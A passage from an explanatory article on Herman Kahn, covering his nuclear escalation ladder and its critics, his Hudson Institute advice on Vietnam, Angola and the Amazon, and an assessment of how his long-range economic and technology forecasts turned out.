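| 1–3 | Subcrisis maneuvering | Solemn and formal declarations (3) | None |
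| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Dramatic military confrontations (9) | Someone "rocks the boat" |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war (12) | People start to believe nuclear war could happen |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Local nuclear war, as a warning (21) | Unmistakably deliberate nuclear use |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Demonstration attack on the enemy's interior (26) | Attacks on a superpower's homeland |
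| 32–38 | Military central wars | Slow-motion war against weapons (34) | Full-scale war, with cities spared |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Slow-motion war against cities (39) | Cities become regular targets |

Suppose the Berlin crisis Kahn imagined in 1960 keeps getting worse. Congress passes a resolution promising to defend the city (rung 3). American and Soviet tanks face each other at a checkpoint (rung 9, the level of the Cuban missile crisis). Fighting breaks out, and thousands of soldiers die without either side using a nuclear weapon (rung 12). The US government moves about a fifth of the people out of its cities (rung 17).

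At rung 21, one side explodes a nuclear weapon over an enemy column, mainly as a warning. If that fails, it might hit an empty desert or mountaintop inside the other superpower (rung 26). In "city trading" (rung 39), the two sides destroy each other's cities one at a time, each waiting for the other to give in. At rung 44, "spasm or insensate war", they stop bargaining and fire everything they have.

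Nuclear weapons also appear below rung 21. In "barely nuclear war" (rung 15), one goes off by accident, or a government uses one and pretends it was an accident. Kahn put the nuclear threshold higher because the other side might still accept such an event as an isolated episode. The historian Lawrence Freedman, whom Prospect interviewed about the ladder, counts almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons after rung 15.

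### Stopping and threatening

Kahn called the ladder a "scenario generator". He wanted leaders to see that they had choices between surrender and all-out war, and that reaching one rung did not commit them to the next. He also compared the ladder to an elevator in a department store with seven floors, each with its own range of options.

The thresholds matter because both sides might stop at them without negotiating first. Kahn thought the clearest threshold was between using and not using nuclear weapons. He expected two or three uses to weaken it, and he thought escalation was more likely to get out of control at the second or third use than at the first. He saw another stopping place just short of attacks on cities. A nuclear war would probably be too short for factories to produce new weapons, so an attacker would gain little by destroying cities early and would lose their inhabitants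 as hostages.

The ladder is also a guide to making threats. A side that is losing at one level can threaten to move up, and the threat is most convincing if that side would do better there. Kahn used the term "escalation dominance" for a marked advantage over part of the ladder. If the United States is stronger from rung 10 to rung 20, for instance, the Soviet Union has to settle or take the much greater risk of going past 20. As Freedman pointed out to Prospect, this leaves the decision to the weaker side, which may choose to escalate.

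Kahn believed that Americans were getting used to the idea of control. He asked audiences what the president would do after a Soviet strike that destroyed only New York. In a passage that Wohlstetter reproduces, Kahn said that by 1965 almost nobody expected an all-out attack in return, and the overwhelming majority wanted President Johnson to call Moscow on the hot line. Five years earlier, he said, most audiences would have chosen a massive response without further communication.

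### Whether the other side sees the same ladder

Michael Krepon (2009), an arms-control analyst who admired Kahn's nerve, wrote that the American literature on escalation assumed Soviet war planners would respect the rungs of the ladder, and that this turned out after the Cold War to be badly mistaken. Kevin Tebbit, a former head of Britain's Ministry of Defence, told Prospect that he and his colleagues used to mock the ladder as "99 steps to Armageddon". Britain and France did not have the forces to climb through all its rungs, and Tebbit thought the concept required an opponent who reasoned as the Americans did.

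Even if both sides are reasonable, they may place the same act on different rungs of the ladder, because Kahn measured escalation in several ways. Krepon lists eight, including the damage done, the precedents broken, the resolve shown and how close all-out war appears to be. A government that counts damage would put the evacuation of a city near the bottom of the ladder, while one that watches for signs of a first strike would put it near the top.

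Kahn knew much of this, and he drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder that differed from the American one. In the civil defense report earlier that year, he and his coauthors had noted a "curious dearth of realistic thinking" about modern war in Soviet strategic publications. They still expected Soviet leaders to be cautious and to avoid a spasm attack. That is some reason to think the Soviets would have held back in a crisis, but not that they would have recognized a bomb on an empty mountaintop as an invitation to bargain.

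Kahn also acknowledged the danger of escalating repeatedly. If each crisis carried a hypothetical 2% risk of war, 20 crises would carry a combined risk of about 33%. He warned that relying on "even slow, rung-by-rung escalation" was dangerous, and admitted that nobody knew the probability of things going wrong. His defense was that governments would escalate anyway and would do it better if they understood the risks. This is persuasive for the lower rungs, where there is a long record of crises that governments stopped. There is no such record above rung 21, and the order of those rungs is Kahn's guess.

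### Vietnam, Angola and the Amazon

Hudson also advised on wars and development projects that were already under way or that governments might actually start, so its advice could be checked against what happened.

*Can We Win in Viet Nam?* (1968) had five authors, all from the institute, and they disagreed. Kahn argued that the United States could win, while William Pfaff and Edmund Stillman criticized American policy. Schneider recalled that Kahn was keen to publish the whole range of views. North Vietnam's victory in 1975 supported the critics. Kahn had at least identified one of the constraints in 1965, when he answered "public opinion" to a reporter who asked why the United States did not use its enormous power in Vietnam.

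In September 1969 Kahn visited Angola as a guest of the Portuguese government, which was fighting three independence movements there. He and a group of American scholars flew over the colony in what he called a "flying think tank". He predicted that Portugal would win, because Angolans would come to prefer Portuguese rule to that of the "small cliques" that led the guerrillas.

Kahn recommended rapid industrial development, including dams on the Congo River. He also proposed a computer database of every Angolan's name, address and political views, which would have let the police arrest the movements' supporters. He wrote that the US government had rejected his idea of a national register as "too authoritarian", but that it was practical for Portugal, a dictatorship. The Portuguese could not afford his program. Officers tired of the colonial wars overthrew the dictatorship in 1974, and Angola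 became independent the next year.

Kahn had reason to expect this. In *On Escalation* he had observed that in almost every colonial conflict since World War II, the colonial power was physically able to suppress the nationalists indefinitely. Many of those powers had left anyway. Kahn based his forecast for Angola on what Angolans would eventually want and gave little weight to how long the Portuguese would keep paying for the war.

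From 1968 Kahn promoted an even larger plan, a series of dams that would turn much of the Amazon basin into "Great Lakes of South America". Ships would connect the industrial cities of Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay with the poorer countries to the north and west, and the dams would provide cheap electricity. He expected towns, farms, logging and oil fields to follow.

Brazil's foreign ministry saw the plan as a way for the United States to dominate the region. The country's military dictatorship limited protest, but opponents formed a national campaign to defend the Amazon and recruited retired army officers, who gave it some protection. The campaign's president, Arthur Cezar Ferreira Reis, was a conservative historian who had recently governed the state of Amazonas. He attacked the plan in a 1969 book on foreign greed for the region. Nobody built the lakes, and Kahn's most lasting effect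 on the Amazon may have been to help create the campaign, one of Brazil's first environmental groups.

### The last nuclear book

Kahn spent much of the 1970s on long-range forecasting, but in the early 1980s he returned to nuclear policy, including missile defense. In the 1960s he had favored a "thin" shield, which, as Wohlstetter explains, could stop a small attack or an accidental launch without threatening the Soviet deterrent. He had doubted that any defense would work well against a massive Soviet attack.

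In March 1983 President Reagan announced a much more ambitious program, aimed at Soviet missiles. Schneider, who served in the Reagan administration, said that Kahn approved of it. He also said that Kahn's belief that it was immoral not to defend the country when it was possible had strongly influenced Reagan. Schneider was a former colleague speaking from memory at Kahn's own institute, so his account needs better evidence.

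Kahn died that July, and *Thinking about the Unthinkable in the 1980s* came out in 1984. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, he supported a policy of no first use of nuclear weapons, as he had for more than twenty years. He thought the only justification for having them was to deter, balance or correct their use by others. He still insisted on planning for the failure of deterrence and called it immoral not to. His nine objectives for nuclear policy included making the weapons "virtually unusable", reducing their prestige, and limiting the damage if somebody used them.

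In the same book he argued that the United States needed escalation dominance over the Soviet Union because it had promised to defend Western Europe. That argument is hard to reconcile with no first use. The American promise had long included a threat to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet armies were winning, a form of what Kahn called Type II deterrence. He could have answered that a capability can put pressure on an opponent without a threat to use it, as he had suggested in *On Escalation*. But Soviet planners facing American forces designed to win at every level would have had little reason to trust a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

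## Long-range forecasting and how the forecasts turned out

Kahn's military work had already led him into forecasting, because planning weapons for a war ten years away means guessing what the world will look like by then. *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate* (Allen, Gastil and colleagues, 1963), a Hudson report that Kahn edited for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, covered a period up to 12 years ahead. By the mid-1960s he was studying the future of whole societies.

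Kahn brought with him the scenario, a description of a sequence of hypothetical events that shows how a situation might develop. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, traces its use in planning to Kahn and his RAND associates in the 1950s and compares their scenarios to the plot synopsis of a play or film. Kahn used them to show the Air Force that a conflict with the Soviet Union could take many courses, some much better than others.

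In the early 1960s, the Hudson Institute wrote a complicated scenario about an uprising in East Germany and the world's response. In his recollections for the institute, William Schneider said Kahn found scenarios more useful for public policy than mathematical models. They brought out the indirect consequences of an event and gave specialists from different fields something definite to object to.

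Scenarios make poor forecasts, though, because a series of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has a probability of only about 11%. Kahn therefore needed another method to forecast the year 2000.

### The standard world

In 1965 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' Commission on the Year 2000 was at work under Daniel Bell, a Hudson consultant. Kahn was a member, and he and his Hudson colleague Anthony Wiener wrote *The Year 2000* (1967) for it. According to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), they compiled the book from five years of Hudson's work, and it made Kahn the leading figure in futurology.

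*The Next Thirty-Three Years* (Kahn and Wiener, 1967), an article based on the book, began with 13 trends that had run for centuries and would probably continue. These included the growth of scientific knowledge, affluence, cities, literacy and the capacity for mass destruction. Another was the spread of "Sensate" culture, a term taken from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin for a worldly, empirical outlook. Kahn and Wiener called the whole set the "multifold trend".

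Kahn and Wiener divided the twentieth century into 33-year periods and asked what a sensible person would have expected at the start of each. In 1900 that person would probably have expected more progress under Western leadership. The next 33 years brought a world war, the fall of five dynasties, Soviet communism and the Great Depression. They thought probably nobody would have predicted most of the events on their lists.

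Kahn and Wiener made a "surprise-free projection" for 2000, which continued existing trends, allowed for expected changes in them, and assumed no event that would surprise the two men. Simply extending population growth gave 7.2 billion people in 2000, for instance, but they expected growth to slow and projected 6.4 billion.

They combined the most likely projections into a "standard world" and built eight "canonical variations" on it. Two had more cooperation between countries than the standard world, three had countries turning inward, and three had more disorder. An eroded communist movement could appear in either an inward-looking world or a disorderly one.

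Kahn and Wiener thought the standard world was less improbable than any other specific future, but they did not claim it would happen. They wrote that 33 years without many political and technological surprises would be very surprising. They suggested that skeptics might use the standard world mainly as something to disagree with. In *Herman Kahn: The Year 2000*, a recorded lecture, Kahn joked that people usually introduced him as "a provocative speaker", which he took to mean that it was all right to listen to him but not to take him seriously.

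Some of the standard world can be compared with what happened:

| | Standard world for 2000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 6.4 billion | About 6.1 billion |
| Chinese population | 1.3 billion | About 1.27 billion |
| US population | 320 million | 281 million |
| US output, in 1965 dollars | Near the top of a range from under $1.5 trillion to nearly $4 trillion | About $2.2 trillion |
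| Soviet Union | An early postindustrial country of 350 million | Dissolved in 1991 |

The population forecasts were good, but the American economy grew much more slowly than Kahn and Wiener expected. Their forecast of a rise from $692 billion in 1965 to $4 trillion in 2000 implied growth of about 5.1% a year, while actual growth was about 3.3%.

The forecast of the political map was less accurate. The standard world still included East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, none of which lasted to 2000 in the form Kahn and Wiener knew. Kirkus Reviews' *Toward the Year 2000* noted the prediction that East Germany would be even more legitimate than in the 1960s.

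The eight variations gave planners more than one future to prepare for, which suited Kahn and Mann's 1957 recommendation of forces that would do reasonably well under many different assumptions. But Kahn and Wiener varied the politics far more than the economics. They assumed that the ten major powers would grow at more or less the same rates in all eight variations, so a planner who prepared for every one would still have been unprepared for a much poorer Soviet Union or a much richer China.

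### One hundred innovations

The best-known part of *The Year 2000* is a table of 100 technical innovations judged "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. Kahn and Wiener expected most people to see the first 25 as progress. They considered the next 25, which included linked computer files of personal information and new surveillance techniques, controversial. They added the last 50 partly to show how easy such a list was to compile.

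The list of likely innovations in *The Year 2000* (1967) includes pocket telephones, home video recorders and television broadcasts direct from satellites to homes. It also includes programmed dreams, undersea colonies and artificial moons for lighting large areas at night.

In 2002 Richard Albright published an evaluation of the list, for which eight people with scientific and industrial experience rated each item from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the authors were thinking). He counted an item as accurate if its average was 2 (a good prediction that had come true) or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard. The highest-rated items included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation and nuclear explosives for excavation were among the lowest rated.

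Albright (2002) found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Computing equipment, unlike hibernation technology, was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Albright thought this explained the difference, because each improvement made more applications affordable.

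The economist John Kay thought the list showed how little most of life had changed. He wrote that someone in 1966 who assumed progress in materials, transport and medicine would continue at the same pace would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. This fits Albright's results, since an item could score well for appearing by 2000 even if its authors had no idea how important it would become.

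Kahn and Wiener expected computers to help with translation, teaching, medical diagnosis and design, and to some degree to act as a "general intellectual collaborator". They also wrote that by 2000 computers would probably match or surpass people in some of the most distinctively human intellectual abilities, perhaps including creative ones. They were not certain of this, but thought that discovering a permanent limit to computers' abilities would be one of the century's most important findings.

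A success rate of 45% may be respectable for such a list, but there is no baseline to compare it with because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same items. The rate is poor if Kahn and Wiener were as confident as they seemed. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each item a great likelihood of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates.

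Muehlhauser used another passage to work out what "a great likelihood" meant. Kahn and Wiener followed the 100 items with 25 less likely ones, which they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That puts the chances of these 25 between 1 in 6 and 5 in 6. If the first 100 were all more likely than these, each must have had a chance above 5 in 6, or about 83%.

Muehlhauser also considered a more generous reading, in which "a great likelihood" could mean a probability as low as 65%. Even then, if Kahn and Wiener agreed with only 90 of the estimates, they should have expected at least 58 successes. They were overconfident on either reading. This is harder to excuse because some items, such as "new techniques in adult education", were so vague that they could hardly fail.

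### Japan and compound growth

Kahn's most famous economic forecast was about Japan. In 1962 the Pentagon asked Hudson whether Japan might build nuclear weapons, and Kahn projected the country's economic growth as part of the answer. Japan's economy was growing at about 8% a year. If that rate held, the economy would double in nine years and grow tenfold in thirty.

The Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded, claims he was the first Western observer to realize that Japan would become the world's second-largest economy, which he expected to happen in the late 1970s. He did take Japanese growth seriously when the country was still fairly poor, and he paid attention to its causes. Schneider remembered him saying that the Japanese followed their growth figures like baseball scores.

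In *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970), Kahn expected Japan to pass the United States in income per head by about 1990 and probably to match its total output by about 2000. *Japan foreseen as No. 1 Power*, an NZPA-Reuter report on the book, quotes him as close to believing that the Japanese had developed an ability to grow at a rate no other country was likely to surpass. Japan's economy was by then growing at more than 10% a year.

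For the first of these forecasts to come true, Japan had to match American income per head by 1990. In 1965 income per head was about $3,560 in the United States and under $1,000 in Japan, so Japan's had to grow at least 5.2 percentage points a year faster for 25 years. A country can do this for a while by adopting machinery and methods that others have already developed, but it has less left to copy as it gets closer to the leader.

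Some people doubted the "superstate" prediction at the time. *The New Balance in Asia*, written when Japan had the world's third-largest economy, questioned it because of the social and biological costs of Japan's growth. That growth fell to about 4% a year after the 1973 oil crisis, and to a little over 1% in the 1990s.

Whether Kahn was right about 1990 depends on how one compares Japanese and American incomes. At market exchange rates, Japanese income per head passed the American figure in the late 1980s, after a steep rise in the yen. But prices were high in Japan, and after adjusting for them, its income per head in 1990 was about four-fifths of the American level. The forecast for 2000 was wrong on either measure. Japan's output that year was a little under half of America's at market exchange rates, and about a third after adjusting for prices.

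Over 30 years, growth of 10% a year multiplies an economy by about 17, while growth of 4% multiplies it by about 3. Japan's economy grew less than threefold between 1970 and 2000. Kahn correctly predicted that it would become one of the world's largest, and Hersh's *Japan's Ascent to the Status of Economic Superpower* later described it as second only to the American economy. But Kahn wrongly expected catch-up growth to continue after Japan had little catching up left to do. Others made the same mistake with much more evidence available. The Cato Institute's *Revisiting the Revisionists* recounts that some American writers were still warning around 1990 that Japan's economic system would leave the United States behind, just before the country's "lost decade".

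Kahn also expected Japanese attitudes to defense, including nuclear weapons, to change in important ways in the early and mid-1970s. Japan ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976 and has never built a nuclear weapon.

Kahn was further off about China. *Han versus Kahn* (Stewart, 2024) quotes a passage from the 1970 book in which he said that a Japanese or an American twenty-first century would not be surprising, a Soviet one would be a little surprising, and a Chinese one even more so. In the same year, the writer Han Suyin predicted that China would be a powerful industrial socialist state by 2001. Kahn and Wiener had listed growth of 10% a year in China among the surprises that their projection excluded. China's economy grew at close to that rate for three decades after 1978 and overtook Japan's in 2010.

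They wrote that Chinese communities prospered almost everywhere except in China, and that nearby economies with Chinese cultural roots were growing at about 8% a year. This suggested that China's policies were holding it back. Because a government can change its policies, the evidence might have made them less sure of their forecast. But a surprise-free projection leaves out changes that the forecasters think unlikely, however large the consequences would be.

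### Two centuries of growth

By the early 1970s many people doubted that rapid growth could continue anywhere. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model that linked population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution. They concluded that if nothing changed, the world would reach its limits within a century, and population and industry would probably then decline suddenly. When they doubled the natural resources in the model, pollution rather than resource depletion caused the collapse.

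The argument of *The Limits to Growth* depended on exponential growth and delay. At the 1970 rate of use, for example, known reserves of chromium would last 420 years. But use was growing at 2.6% a year, and if that growth continued, the reserves would last only 95 years. Even five times as much chromium would last only 154 years. *The Limits to Growth* argued that by the time society noticed a limit, it might be too late to stop, so society should deliberately stabilize population and industrial capital while it still could.

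Kahn, William Brown and Leon Martel replied in *The Next 200 Years* (1976). They placed their own time near the middle of a 400-year transition from a poor world to a rich one:

| | 1976 | 2176 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 4.1 billion | 15 billion |
| World output | $5.5 trillion | $300 trillion |
| Output per head | $1,300 | $20,000 |

They allowed for errors of a factor of two in population, five in total output and three in output per head. The central figures require output to grow by only about 2% a year on average, so Kahn's most optimistic forecast assumed that growth would slow far below the world's 1960s pace of roughly 5%. At 5%, output would grow about 17,000-fold in two centuries instead of 55-fold.

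Kahn and his coauthors thought growth would slow mainly because of people's choices. As people get richer, they have fewer children, want more leisure, and spend more of their money on services. Poor countries would grow faster for a while because they could borrow technology from rich countries and sell to them. Shortages would raise prices, which would lead companies to find new deposits, use materials more efficiently, or switch to substitutes. In this view, halting growth would mainly hurt the poor, who had the most to gain from more growth.

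They treated the energy crisis of the 1970s in the same way. Schneider recalled for the Hudson Institute that Kahn considered energy an administrative issue, and that Brown, an engineer, pointed to huge deposits of natural gas in high-pressure underground zones. The United States later found much more gas, but mostly in shale.

The chromium example shows how much the dispute depended on whether demand would keep growing exponentially. If use grew at 2.6% a year for 50 years and then leveled off, the known reserves would last about 137 years, compared with 95 if growth continued. Reserves five times as large would last almost 600 years, compared with 154. New deposits and better mining would therefore add centuries if demand leveled off, but far less time if it kept growing exponentially. Each side had a good argument if its assumption about demand was right.

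The evidence since then favors Kahn on population. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has fallen below 1%, mostly because parents have chosen smaller families. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at a little over 10 billion this century, well below Kahn's central figure but within his range.

Pollution is a harder test of his view. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a society that slows its emissions only when it is rich enough to care may already have done much of the damage. *The Limits to Growth* warned about this kind of delay. Its main projection put the collapse in the twenty-first century, so the prosperity of the 1980s and 1990s did not refute it.

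Kahn continued the argument in his last economic books. *World Economic Development* (1979) described the years since 1973 as a period of malaise after an exceptional boom, but forecast continued growth. In another book that year, he and Thomas Pepper wrote that the Japanese had lost heart after catching up with the West. According to Kirkus Reviews (1979), they partly blamed opponents of growth and urged Japan to become the first fully postindustrial society. *The Coming Boom* (1982) predicted an American revival. The country was in a deep recession when the book came out, but an expansion began that winter and lasted until 1990. Kahn died suddenly of a stroke on July 7, 1983, at his home in Chappaqua, New York, at 61.
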